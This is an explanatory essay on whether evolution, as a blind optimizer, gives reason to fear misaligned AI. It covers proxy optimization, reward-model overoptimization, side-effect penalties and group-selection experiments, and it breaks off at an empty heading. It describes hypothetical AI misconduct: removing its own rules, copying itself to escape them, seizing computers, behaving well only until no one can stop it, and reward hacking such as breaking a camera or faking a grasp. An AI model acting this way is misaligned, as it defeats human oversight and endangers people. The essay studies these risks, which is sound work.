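# Whether Evolution, as a Blind Optimizer, Gives Reason to Fear Misaligned AI

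## The argument and the two ways it uses evolution

People who argue from evolution claim that the history of life gives reason to expect trouble from powerful artificial intelligence (AI). Their concern is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what people want from it. A system that pursues something else is misaligned. Natural selection is relevant because it is a powerful search process that nobody directs, and because it produced human minds, whose aims look quite unlike the standard by which selection worked. Critics reply that selection has no goal that humans could have failed to meet, that engineers train AI in a different way, or that evolution gives grounds for optimism.

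The blogger Scott Alexander illustrates the worry in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), written for lay readers. He imagines people who want a superintelligence, a hypothetical mind much more intelligent than any human, to cure cancer. They cannot dictate each step, because anyone who knew every step could cure cancer unaided, so they give the AI the goal and let it choose the method. Alexander supposes that it judges plans by how much cancer remains, how quickly they work, and how likely they are to succeed. A plan to break into a nuclear base, launch every missile and kill everyone would do well on all three criteria, because it would leave no cancer, work quickly, and be more likely to succeed than any drug.

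Alexander writes that people would never consider this plan because they "instinctively balance thousands of different considerations" in whatever they do. He grants that a superintelligence would be clever enough to know that nobody wants the plan, but knowing what people want is different from being motivated by it, and the command mentioned only cancer. He compares this to people who understand that sexual desire evolved because it led to reproduction and still use contraception.

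Alexander thinks extra rules do not help much. An AI ordered to cure cancer without killing anybody would still prefer the missiles to the medicines and treat the rule as an obstacle. It might delete the rule from its own program or, if another rule forbids that, build a copy of itself without the rule. It might also release a deadly virus and attribute the deaths to the virus. An order to cause no deaths at all could block a genuine cure, because someone among a million people it saves will surely go on to commit murder. A goal with no end point also gives an AI a motive to seize power. Suppose an AI has a year to compute as many digits of pi as it can, and its own hardware can manage a trillion. It could compute far more by taking over a supercomputer two hundred times as fast, and more still by taking over every computer there is. Alexander would like to solve this with an AI that shares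 human morality instead of obeying a list of rules, but he concedes that nobody knows how to write human morality down.

He had told a similar story in 2015 on his blog, Slate Star Codex. In that version, while people can easily shut the AI down, its best route to a cure is to research medicines, which people will support. Once nobody can stop it, its most effective route is to destroy humanity. On this account, an AI's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of how it will behave once it is strong.

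### Selection, fitness and blindness

An optimizer is a process or agent that searches among options and keeps those that score higher by some criterion, called its objective. A chess program that searches for strong moves is an optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) points out that a bottle cap is not an optimizer, because although it keeps water in the bottle, its designer did the searching.

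Natural selection is an optimizer in this broad sense. Organisms vary, their offspring inherit some of the variation, and variants that leave more copies of their genes become more common. Mutation generates new variants at random, and nonrandom selection among them has produced eyes and wings over millions of years. The objective is roughly inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes, through its own offspring and through relatives who share them.

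In *An Alien God*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, gives the example of a gene that makes its carrier give up one unit of resources so that a brother gains three. The brother has a 50 per cent chance of carrying the same gene, so on average the gene gains one and a half units for the one it loses, and it can spread. The 50 per cent figure applies only to genes that vary within the population. Yudkowsky notes in a companion essay, *Thou Art Godshatter*, that humans share about 95 per cent of their genes with chimpanzees, but that overlap does not make chimpanzees kin in the relevant sense.

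Writers often call selection blind, by which they mean several things. One is that selection has no foresight. In the human retina the light-sensitive cells sit behind the nerves, which leaves a blind spot. An engineer would turn the retina round, but no single mutation does that, and an animal with a half-turned retina cannot see, so the halfway stage dies out regardless of what might have followed. Another is that selection has no intention. Yudkowsky compares it to water flowing downhill, because genes that replicate more often become more frequent without anybody deciding that they should. A third is that selection is unaffected by anything that makes no difference to reproduction. Old elephants starve when their last set of teeth falls out. They will have no more calves, so a painless death would neither raise nor lower their fitness, and selection does not favour one.

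### Gradient descent, reward and proxies

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on very many adjustable parameters. Engineers set these using gradient descent rather than by hand, repeatedly changing every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers a measured error. In the lecture notes *Deep Learning for Physicists*, Hanada (2026) compares this to searching for the lowest point of a landscape in the dark by putting down a ball, letting it roll a little, stopping it, and repeating. If J is the error and θ a parameter, each step replaces θ with θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where ε is a small number called the learning rate. Because the slope ∂J/∂θ points uphill, subtracting it moves the parameter downhill, and for small enough ε each parameter's change lowers the error by about ε·(∂J/∂θ)². The ball comes to rest in a hollow, though not necessarily the deepest one.

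In reinforcement learning, the measured quantity is a reward, a score for what the system did. Training makes the system more likely to repeat what scored well. For chatbots, the reward often comes from a second network. People pick the better of two answers, and the second network learns to predict their choices and then scores the chatbot's answers in their place. The trainers want good answers, but they measure a prediction of which answers people will prefer. A measurable stand-in for what someone wants is called a proxy.

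A proxy leaves room for reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. Hanada repeats a standard hypothetical case in which a cleaning robot earns reward whenever it detects no trash, so it breaks its own camera.

### The process comparison

One way to use evolution, the process comparison, is to liken the AI to natural selection itself. Alexander's missile story does not mention evolution, but the people in it are in the same position as Yudkowsky's elephants, because what happens to them does not count toward the score. The argument runs as follows.

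1. Natural selection ranks variants by a single criterion, the spread of genes, and gives no weight to anything else.
2. Where something of value, such as an animal's freedom from pain, makes no difference to that criterion, selection does nothing to protect it; where it lowers fitness, selection works against it.
3. An AI that ranks plans by one objective likewise gives no weight to what the objective leaves out.
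4. Any objective that people manage to write down leaves out most of what they value.
5. A sufficiently capable AI can find and carry out plans that score very high and destroy much of what the objective leaves out.

Therefore a sufficiently capable AI with such an objective will probably destroy things that people value, including human lives, while scoring well on it.

The destruction is a side effect, a change in the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes. In *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue between a fictional pessimist and optimist, the pessimist bluntly claims that as optimizers get more powerful, nothing survives unless their objective explicitly values it.

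The word "blind" applies only partly to AI. An AI that plans can look ahead, as Alexander's does, while natural selection cannot. But like selection, it gives no weight to whatever its objective omits.

### The product comparison

In the product comparison, AI training takes the place of natural selection, and the AI takes the place of a creature that selection made.

1. Natural selection shaped the ancestors of humans by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness.
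2. The people who resulted do not, for the most part, aim at fitness. They pursue food, sex, friendship, status and much else that tended to go with fitness in the conditions in which their ancestors lived.
3. In modern conditions, with modern technology, people pursue these things in ways that do little for fitness or reduce it.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in the relevant respect: it keeps whatever inner workings produce high-scoring behaviour during training, whatever those workings aim at.
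5. A highly capable AI will meet conditions, and have options, unlike those of its training.

Therefore a highly capable AI that comes out of gradient descent will probably pursue aims that matched the training objective only during training.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defends the fourth premise with the example of squirrels. Squirrels' ancestors had to survive winters long before any of them had a brain that could connect winter, food and mating. Selection could produce an instinct to hide nuts much more easily than it could produce a squirrel that stored nuts as part of a plan to spread its genes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that gradient descent also tends to favor whatever mechanism most easily improves the score right away. They suspect that chatbots flatter users because training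 rewarded praise and so produced an impulse to flatter instead of the habit of helping that the designers wanted.

Alexander's 2015 post gives a parallel for the fifth premise. Heroin affects rats much as it affects humans, yet hundreds of millions of years of selection produced no defence against it, because no animal could make heroin until recently. A brain design that served rats well became dangerous in humans, who knew enough chemistry to make the drug.

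Writers rely on this comparison to very different degrees. Hubinger and colleagues offered it as an "evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that such a thing can happen. They did not expect it to survive close scrutiny and rested their case on other arguments. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on it much more. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, which criticizes their book, describes it as their primary argument that alignment by gradient descent will fail. Hanada uses the comparison to explain to students why a trained system may have an objective of its own.

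### Two different failures

The process comparison predicts an AI that pursues its given objective too literally, while the product comparison predicts one that pursues a different objective. Hubinger and colleagues call these the outer and inner alignment problems. The outer problem is the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they specify. The inner problem is the gap between that objective and the one the trained system has, and a system with this gap has inner misalignment.

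Their toy example is an agent that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward whenever it reaches a door. Every door in training is red. Later the agent meets mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors. It may go to the blue doors, or it may walk skilfully past them to a red object, because "reach something red" earned exactly as much reward in training as "reach a door". Going to the red object would be inner misalignment. An excessively literal agent would instead head for the door every time and trample anything in its way, because the reward counted only doors.

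A penalty for trampling is the right kind of fix for the literal agent, though it may not be enough. It would not help with the agent that seeks red things, whose trainers would need to vary the colour of the doors. The literal agent also keeps a high score while things that nobody measured get worse, but the other agent's score falls as soon as conditions change, even though it is as competent as before.

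People also play different roles in the two comparisons. In the process comparison, they correspond to the elephants, which are outside the objective. In the product comparison, the trainers correspond to natural selection, and Yudkowsky and Soares explicitly give humans this role in the development of modern AI.

Contraception can illustrate either failure, which makes the two easy to confuse. Which one it illustrates depends on what corresponds to the objective that the programmers wrote. Alexander compares the programmers' command to the sexual urge. Evolution gave people the urge, and they follow it exactly but aren't motivated by its purpose. Hubinger and colleagues compare the training objective to fitness, which makes the urge an unintended goal that training produced.

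Some writers also combine the two comparisons into one argument, in which training gives a system a goal that nobody intended and the system then pursues that goal with no regard for anything else. The pessimist in *The Standard Analogy* argues this way, and so do Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect an AI to pursue something humans would find pointless and to cause human extinction as a side effect. This combined argument needs the premises of both comparisons.

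### Evolution as reassurance

Some people cite evolution to calm the same fears. *The Selfish Machine* describes the worry they have in mind: if intelligences far superior to ours had a human-like desire for domination and resources, meeting them would not bode well for humanity. They argue that we should not expect an AI to have such drives. Animals fear death, fight rivals and seek rank because ancestors with those drives left more descendants, and an AI has no such ancestors. This argument is about where particular motives come from, so it does not address Alexander's cancer-curing AI, which kills everyone without fear, anger or ambition.

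A separate argument uses evolution as a forecast, in which natural selection would act on a population of many AI agents. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes this argument and contrasts it with earlier accounts of AI risk. Those accounts compare an advanced AI agent to an optimizer, while the paper compares AI agents to life.

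## Why an optimizer disregards what its objective leaves out

The process comparison rests on a claim about optimizers in general, including natural selection. Writers on AI risk usually quote the computer scientist Stuart Russell for this claim. He wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and that if people care about one of those, the outcome may be very bad. He compared this to the stories of King Midas and the genie in the lamp, in which "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want."

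If an objective leaves out a variable, changing that variable does not by itself affect the score. But if the change even slightly improves something the objective does measure, a plan that includes it scores higher, however large the change. The optimizer therefore keeps changing the variable until something else, such as a physical limit, stops it.

An optimizer sacrifices something its objective leaves out only if keeping it would mean doing worse on the objective, as happens when the two compete for land, money, energy, time or attention. A chess program has no effect on the colour of the players' chairs and wouldn't win more games if it did, so it has no reason to change the colour. An omitted variable may even benefit, as when a factory that maximizes output keeps its workers healthy because sick workers produce less. Greater capability tends to create more competition for resources.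 For example, a chess program that could buy hardware would have a use for electricity that other people need.

The essay *AGI is likely to be cautious* disputes Russell's claim that extreme values occur "often". It argues that they are likely only if the system knows its environment perfectly, which no real system does. Ignorance does give a system a reason to avoid drastic plans, but only those that might backfire on its own objective. It gives no reason to spare something that doesn't affect that objective. Such caution probably slows the optimization more than it changes its direction.

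### Dividing twelve units of land

Suppose a town has twelve units of land to divide among homes, factories and farms. The true value of a division is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each extra unit given to a use adds less than the one before. The town leaves the planning to an AI that maximizes a proxy, the sum of the square roots of the amounts for homes and factories only.

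The town starts with 1 unit of homes, 1 of factories and 10 of farms, for a true value of √1 + √1 + √10 = 5.16. The AI converts farmland to homes and factories because that raises its proxy score. At first this also raises the true value, which peaks at 6 when there are 4 units of each. After that, the remaining farmland is worth more to the town than the homes and factories that replace it. But the proxy score still rises, so the AI continues until there are 6 units of homes, 6 of factories and no farms. The true value is then 4.90, lower than at the start.

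Most of the damage comes very late. The true value stays above its starting level until less than 0.08 units of farmland remain, so a citizen comparing the town with its original state would have approved of the AI at almost any point.

Now suppose the town can't import food, so running out of farmland would be a disaster. One way to represent this is to use the natural logarithm of the amount of farmland as its value, instead of the square root, because the logarithm falls without limit as the amount approaches zero.

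| Homes, factories, farms | Proxy | True value, square root for farms | True value, logarithm for farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 10 | 2.000 | 5.16 | 4.30 |
| 4, 4, 4 | 4.000 | 6.00 | 5.39 |
| 5.5, 5.5, 1 | 4.690 | 5.69 | 4.69 |
| 5.995, 5.995, 0.01 | 4.897 | 5.00 | 0.29 |
| 6, 6, 0 | 4.899 | 4.90 | falls without limit |

The best division in both towns is 4 units of each. The AI has the same proxy in both towns, so it does the same thing in both, which causes a modest loss in one and ruins the other. It takes even the last hundredth of a unit of farmland, though this adds only 0.002 to the proxy.

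If the AI could build only on land reclaimed from the sea, the farms would stay at 10 units and every increase in its score would benefit the town, even though the proxy would still be just as incomplete.

### The theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general result of this kind about a human who can change the world only through a robot. They make these assumptions:

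- The world has L attributes that the human cares about. The human's utility U is continuous and strictly increases with each attribute.
- A state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where the cost C is continuous and also strictly increases with each attribute. All the attributes therefore compete. Each attribute also has a floor, a lowest value it can take.
- The robot's proxy depends on fewer than L attributes, strictly increases with each of those, and never changes.
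- The robot keeps improving the proxy until it approaches the highest value that any possible state allows.

If the process settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, which would relax the constraint and let the robot increase an attribute that the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy's value, so the state would not be final.

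This alone does not make the final state bad, since people might care very little about the missing attributes. The main theorem adds the condition that, for every number u, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and have utility of at least u, ignoring the floors, is compact (closed and bounded). Roughly, going far enough in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or worse than u. Then for any u, however low, and any missing attribute, there is a floor low enough that optimizing the proxy eventually brings utility down to u or below. If the condition fails, this result does not hold for some incomplete proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that diminishing returns, together with some technical restrictions, are enough to satisfy the condition.

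A reviewer for NeurIPS (2020), the machine learning conference that published the paper, summarized the theorem by saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The harm therefore depends heavily on whether there is a limit to how bad outcomes can get. In the town that can import food, every division of the twelve units is worth at least 3.46, so no planner can do arbitrarily badly there.

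In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives an example with two features, x and y, in which true utility is x + y, neither feature can fall below zero, and the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Maximizing a proxy that counts only x leads to about x = 4.25 and y = 0. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), with utility 6, and a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), with utility 4. The compactness condition holds in both cases, so it can't determine whether optimizing the proxy does harm or good. Neth also objects that the condition excludes every utility function with a lower limit, even though optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm when utility has such a limit.

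He proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when some feature missing from the proxy is above its floor today and every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. When it holds, optimizing the proxy all the way leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The importing town meets the condition when it starts with 10 units of farms, because the best it can do with no farms is 4.90. Had it started with all 12 units as farmland, worth 3.46, the same AI would have left it better off. Actual Balance is a much weaker claim than the theorem's, which is that the loss can be arbitrarily large, but it is easier to believe about the real world. It requires only that people can rank states and that something they forgot to mention currently matters a lot.

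The assumption most likely to hold in real systems is that the proxy is incomplete. The assumption that attributes compete for resources holds in many cases but not all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a recommender system that divides its users' limited attention among advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure, while well-being is extremely hard to measure. In their simulation, every pair of attributes they used as the proxy eventually produced a loss.

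The theorem assumes that the robot optimizes an unchanging proxy to the limit. This mostly isn't true today, because developers end training runs and revise their objectives when they see bad results. How bad the outcome can get depends on how much the system can affect. A bad recommender can ruin a website, but its users can leave, whereas an AI that could kill everyone could do far more harm. The model also contains no uncertainty and doesn't predict how soon the decline begins. The conference's meta-review listed applicability to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns. The theorem is best read as describing what very strong optimization of a fixed, incomplete objective would do. It doesn't show whether anyone will build such an optimizer.

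### Goodhart's law and learned reward models

Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, is an adage from economics that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Later theoretical work calls a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites a proof that, if the system can choose any randomized way of behaving, a proxy is unhackable only when either it or the true reward is constant. A constant reward gives a system nothing to pursue, so essentially every useful proxy can in principle go wrong, though the proof does not show that it will.

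Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far optimizing against a proxy goes wrong in language models. They studied reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers in place of people. Asking people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's judgements. Then they optimized a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

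They optimized with reinforcement learning and, separately, with best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, which researchers call overoptimization.

Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of how far the optimized model's answers had moved from the original model's, measured by KL divergence. With d as the square root of that divergence, they found that the gold score was close to d(α − βd) for best-of-n and d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. The constant α reflects how quickly the score improves at first, and β reflects how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers derived the best-of-n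 formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted a run with n up to 60,000.

Larger proxy models had a smaller β. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance.

Gao and colleagues concluded that the true score falls, rather than levelling off, mainly because optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the proxy may reward length well past the point where it helps. They compared this to the missing attributes in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Suppose instead that the proxy equals the true score plus random noise, both normally distributed. Picking high proxy scores then partly picks answers whose noise happens to be high. If the noise varies as much as the true score, only half of the apparent gain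 is real, but the true score still rises, so this kind of noise alone would not explain the fall.

Later work has found the same pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for answer length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes overoptimization as remarkably consistent across methods and model sizes, and reports that it can appear before the first pass through the training data is complete.

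Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. This is because the gain from picking the best of many random candidates grows slowly, and a limited set of comparisons identifies good candidates only among the answers it covers. K should therefore grow only as fast as log M, because a smaller K wastes information and a larger one risks overoptimization.

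They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, even when random noise reversed about a third of the labels. It also implies small gains from more data, since a 500-fold increase across that range raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well in several of the tests, so the slow growth is better established than the exact formula. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of human judges, and they reweighted or selected existing answers without training a new policy.

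It is less clear whether more capable systems overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues compared language models of two sizes and found almost no difference in how much they overoptimized. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites experiments in which more capable agents often reached a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than weaker ones. It also cites a case in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model overoptimized less than a 1-billion-parameter model.

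The only loss in these experiments was a lower score for written answers, which is far from a catastrophe. If the formulas held indefinitely, the loss would have no limit, but Gao and colleagues warned against extrapolating them, partly because a more capable system might deliberately manipulate the proxy, which theirs were too weak to do. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, accept that most known reward hacking is benign and that changing the objective usually fixes it. But they prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe because of its competence, even though simple or random behaviour would be safe.

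Their companion paper, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), defines catastrophe with two reference points. One is the value people would get if nobody deployed the agent. The other, typically far worse, is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. People have spent a long time changing the world to suit themselves, and a catastrophic agent undoes those benefits. Experiments with chatbots probably look so mild because a bad answer undoes very little.

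### Stopping early or changing the proxy

Optimizing less can prevent this failure, but the right amount can't be determined from the proxy alone. The town's AI would have been a great success if somebody had stopped it at 4 units of each, and Marklund and colleagues likewise find that limiting an agent's capabilities by the right amount both averts catastrophe and produces something valuable. But the town's proxy rises smoothly through the best point, and Gao and colleagues could see the peak in their experiments only because they had a gold model. They also tried a penalty on KL divergence, a common way to restrain reinforcement learning. In their setup, it worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score for the same divergence.

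A related idea is to ask for a sensible amount instead of the maximum. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* points out that Russell's claim is much less obvious when the variables only have to reach "plausible" values. An AI told to provide 4 units of homes and 4 of factories would leave the farms alone once it had provided them. But this fails if the AI then maximizes its certainty of having met the target, because it could always spend more resources on another precaution.

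People can also change the proxy as they go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility that a little more of it adds, divided by the resources it takes. If the proxy always includes the most sensitive attributes and the robot wastes nothing, small enough steps are guaranteed to increase utility. In the importing town, a little more housing is at first worth about three times as much as a little more farmland, so the proxy should omit farms. At 4 units of each, the sensitivities are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. The robot must also move slowly enough for people to react, and must not interfere when they change its objective.

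Neth replies that this assumes most of the problem is already solved. People use proxies because they can't measure everything that matters, and anyone who could measure the sensitivity of every attribute would hardly need one. He suggests instead running the optimizer, stopping it when things get worse, and trying a better proxy. That requires people to know only whether true value is rising or falling, though this can be hard to tell because harm may appear late or have some other cause. People must also be able to switch the system off.

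### Penalties for side effects

Designers could instead tell the system not to change anything they didn't mention. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, if the missing attributes can't change, every gain in a well-chosen proxy is a gain in utility. But this restriction can also block improvements. If the town's farms were frozen at 10 units, the remaining 2 units would already be divided in the best way, so utility would stay at 5.16 and never reach 6.

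Since designers can't list everything they forgot, practical proposals penalize change in some general form. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the situations the agent can still bring about with those it could have brought about had it done nothing. It penalizes the agent for every situation that has become harder to reach. Breaking a vase therefore brings a larger penalty than moving a chair, because the agent can move the chair back but can't restore the vase.

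Attainable utility preservation, a method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, starts from a set of additional goals, which may be arbitrary. Before each action, the agent estimates how well it could achieve each of those goals after acting and after doing nothing. The method penalizes any difference, whether a gain or a loss. An agent that seizes a power station becomes better able to achieve almost any goal, so the penalty discourages acquiring power as well as breaking things.

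Both methods need a baseline, and choosing one is difficult. If the baseline is a world in which the agent never acted, an agent that has cured a patient can reduce its penalty by letting the patient die afterwards. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, but it can miss harm that an earlier action set in motion unless the agent also predicts delayed effects.

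It is also hard to choose the size of the penalty. A large one makes the agent useless and a small one permits serious harm, and the most valuable tasks, such as eliminating a disease, are meant to change the world a great deal. No one can calculate which of all possible situations remain reachable in the real world, so the designers have to choose a simplified description, and the penalty doesn't protect whatever they leave out of it. A capable agent might also escape the penalty by building a copy of itself that lacks it, as Alexander's AI does to escape its rules. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect robust versions of the penalty to remain difficult for similar reasons.

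### Uncertainty and objectives learned from people

A system could also treat its stated objective as incomplete evidence of what people want. Suppose the town's AI assigns a 50 per cent probability to farms mattering as much as homes and factories do. To maximize expected value, it would keep 1.33 units of farmland, and the town would end at 5.77, fairly close to the ideal 6. At 10 per cent, it would keep only 0.06 units, and the town would end at 5.13, just below where it started. Uncertainty therefore gives more protection to things the system considers more likely to matter, but none to things that neither the system nor its designers thought of.

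Current training methods use simpler forms of this idea. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) lists several remedies for overoptimization, including estimating the reward model's uncertainty, retraining it, and merging several models. If some reward models in a group give an answer a low score, the system can score it cautiously. This helps when the models' errors differ, but if they all leave out the same thing, their agreement is weak evidence that the answer is good.

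The other hope is that the system can learn its objective from people, instead of someone having to write it down. This improves on a list of rules, because a learned reward model can pick up considerations that no programmer would think to mention. But the reward models in the overoptimization experiments were also learned, and they still failed when optimized hard. Fresh feedback helps, because it covers the new kinds of answer that optimization produces. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds, with a new reward model each time, adds βd log k to the final score, so each extra round adds less than the one before. A later analysis by Wolf and colleagues, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* summarizes, also finds that retraining slows overoptimization, with shrinking gains.

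People are also imperfect judges. Gao and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball when it was not. More feedback of the same kind would only have made the false grasp more convincing.

### Systems that understand language

Many people now find stories about over-literal machines dated, and see no reason to expect a modern language model to behave like a genie. A model asked to cure cancer correctly interprets the request as one for living patients, and it will normally answer accordingly. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, in which hardly anybody means such a request literally.

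This is a good objection to the simplest form of the genie story, because a capable system can fill in most of the exceptions that people don't spell out. *Superintelligence FAQ* distinguishes knowing what people want from being motivated by it. That distinction still holds, but it gives no reason to think that a particular system lacks the motivation.

In a chatbot, the objective in the sense of Russell's claim is the training score. The user's instruction is part of the input, and the system learns to read it sensibly through training. The system will probably follow the intended reading if the training score favoured it and the people or models doing the scoring could recognize it. If they could not recognize it, as with the robotic hand, training rewards whatever looks right to them, and a better grasp of language may make a system better at producing that. Systems are now much less likely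 to misread an instruction, but the training score is an incomplete objective that users never see.

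## What selection has done when only one trait counted

Natural selection and animal breeding can be used to test the process comparison without relying on idealized robots. Biologists have watched both work by a narrow criterion for many generations and recorded what happened to other traits.

### Predators that spare their prey

Until the 1960s, many biologists expected selection to protect more than the trait it selected for. The zoologist Vero Wynne-Edwards, along with Warder Allee and J. L. Brereton, believed that predators restrain their breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. If foxes ate every rabbit, they would starve, so populations of restrained foxes ought to outlast populations of greedy ones and take over their territory. This would be group selection, in which genes spread because groups carrying them survive or multiply while others die out.

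The American biologist George Williams attacked this way of thinking in *Adaptation and Natural Selection* (1966). He argued that biologists shouldn't explain a trait by its benefit to the group when its benefit to individuals is enough to explain it. A bird that lays fewer eggs than it could may not be doing so to spare the food supply. Suppose that eight small eggs each have a 30 per cent chance of producing an adult, and four large ones each have a 75 per cent chance. The smaller clutch then produces more adults on average, 3 rather than 2.4.

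Real restraint, which leaves an animal with fewer offspring, is much harder for selection to produce. Yudkowsky explains why in *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*. When some foxes hold back, the rabbits they spare also feed the cubs of foxes that don't, and those foxes have more cubs. A gene for restraint can spread only if C/B < F_ST, where C is the number of offspring the restrained fox loses, B is the number its neighbours gain, and F_ST is the average relatedness between neighbours. If a fox gives up one cub and its neighbours gain four between them, the average relatedness has to exceed a quarter.

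In a simulation that the essay cites, each group had 25 members, altruism reduced an individual's fitness by 3 per cent, and purely altruistic groups were twice as fit as purely selfish ones. Altruists and selfish individuals both persisted, but doubling either the group size or the reduction in fitness eliminated the altruists. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions that favour group selection: small groups of close relatives that rarely exchange members and sometimes die out completely. Most biologists think this combination is rare in nature, though the debate continues. Real populations of predators and prey often crash.

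The foxes are a harder case for optimists than Yudkowsky's starving elephants, because the supply of rabbits affects every fox's fitness. Selection still fails to protect that supply, because a fox that spares a rabbit gains no advantage over other foxes.

### Wade's beetles

A decade after Williams's book, the biologist Michael Wade created strong group selection in a laboratory. *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (Wade 1976) describes how he kept separate populations of a flour beetle and chose among them every 37 days. In one series he bred the next populations from those with the most adults, and in another from those with the fewest. A control series had no selection between populations, so he could see what selection among individuals did by itself.

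Group selection was powerful. After nine rounds, lines selected for large populations averaged 178 adults and lines selected for small populations averaged 20, according to the summary in *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*.

Yudkowsky writes in his essay that when beetles in this experiment were selected for small populations, the adults evolved to eat eggs and larvae, "especially female larvae," rather than to breed less.

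Wade's measurements support only part of this. He tested nine traits, including cannibalism, fertility and development time. On average, adults from the small-population lines ate fewer eggs and larvae than control adults. But the small-population lines differed significantly from one another in five of the nine traits. Some were more cannibalistic than the controls, while others developed more slowly or laid fewer eggs. Wade concluded that "there are many ways to achieve low population size." He did not report that the beetles preferred to eat female larvae.

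Lines with so few adults can still look normal or better on average if each line is weak in a different trait. Suppose a population's size is the product of three factors: eggs laid, the share of young that escape cannibalism, and speed of development. Three populations each have a different factor at 0.2 times the control level and the other two at 1.5 times. Each factor then averages about 1.07 times the control level across the three populations, but each population is only 0.2 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.45 times the size of the control.

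Cannibalism was one of several results, and lower fertility was another. The early group selectionists had hoped for roughly the second, although nothing suggests that these beetles laid fewer eggs for anyone's benefit. The experiment supports the more general claim that selecting for a number favors whatever traits produce that number. Wade selected for few adults, and a population could meet that criterion by laying fewer eggs or by eating its young.

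### Predicting the solution one would like

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Anthropomorphic Optimism*, uses the group selectionists to explain a mistake that he thinks people also make about AI. Somebody whose tribe is running out of food might suggest that each couple have only one child, but it would not occur to them that everyone could have as many children as possible and then eat each other's daughters. Human brains search efficiently, so they don't generate most of the options that people would rank very low.

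But an option's rank depends on who or what ranks it. Selection doesn't favor solutions because people find them decent, and random mutation doesn't produce those first. Yudkowsky thinks that the biologists used their own preferences to find an appealing solution, then looked for reasons why selection would arrive at it too. If someone had told them that evolution doesn't think like a person, they would have agreed and kept their conclusion. He expects people to reason the same way about an AI, finding arguments for why any intelligent system would choose what they would choose.

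One reader objected that humans short of resources have often chosen the harsh solution, enslaving their neighbours and preventing them from having children. Yudkowsky replied that he had claimed only that the group selectionists hadn't thought of such things, not that no human would. The objection still matters because it means human and inhuman solutions differ less than the essay implies.

The beetles are also an awkward example for him because he replaced one confident prediction about how selection would keep numbers down with another, and the real lines responded in several different ways. His advice to ask what scores well, instead of what would be nice, is still sound. It gives people a reason not to rely on a pleasant outcome, but they can't use it to predict which unpleasant outcome will occur, or whether the outcome will be unpleasant at all.

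### Hens that share a cage

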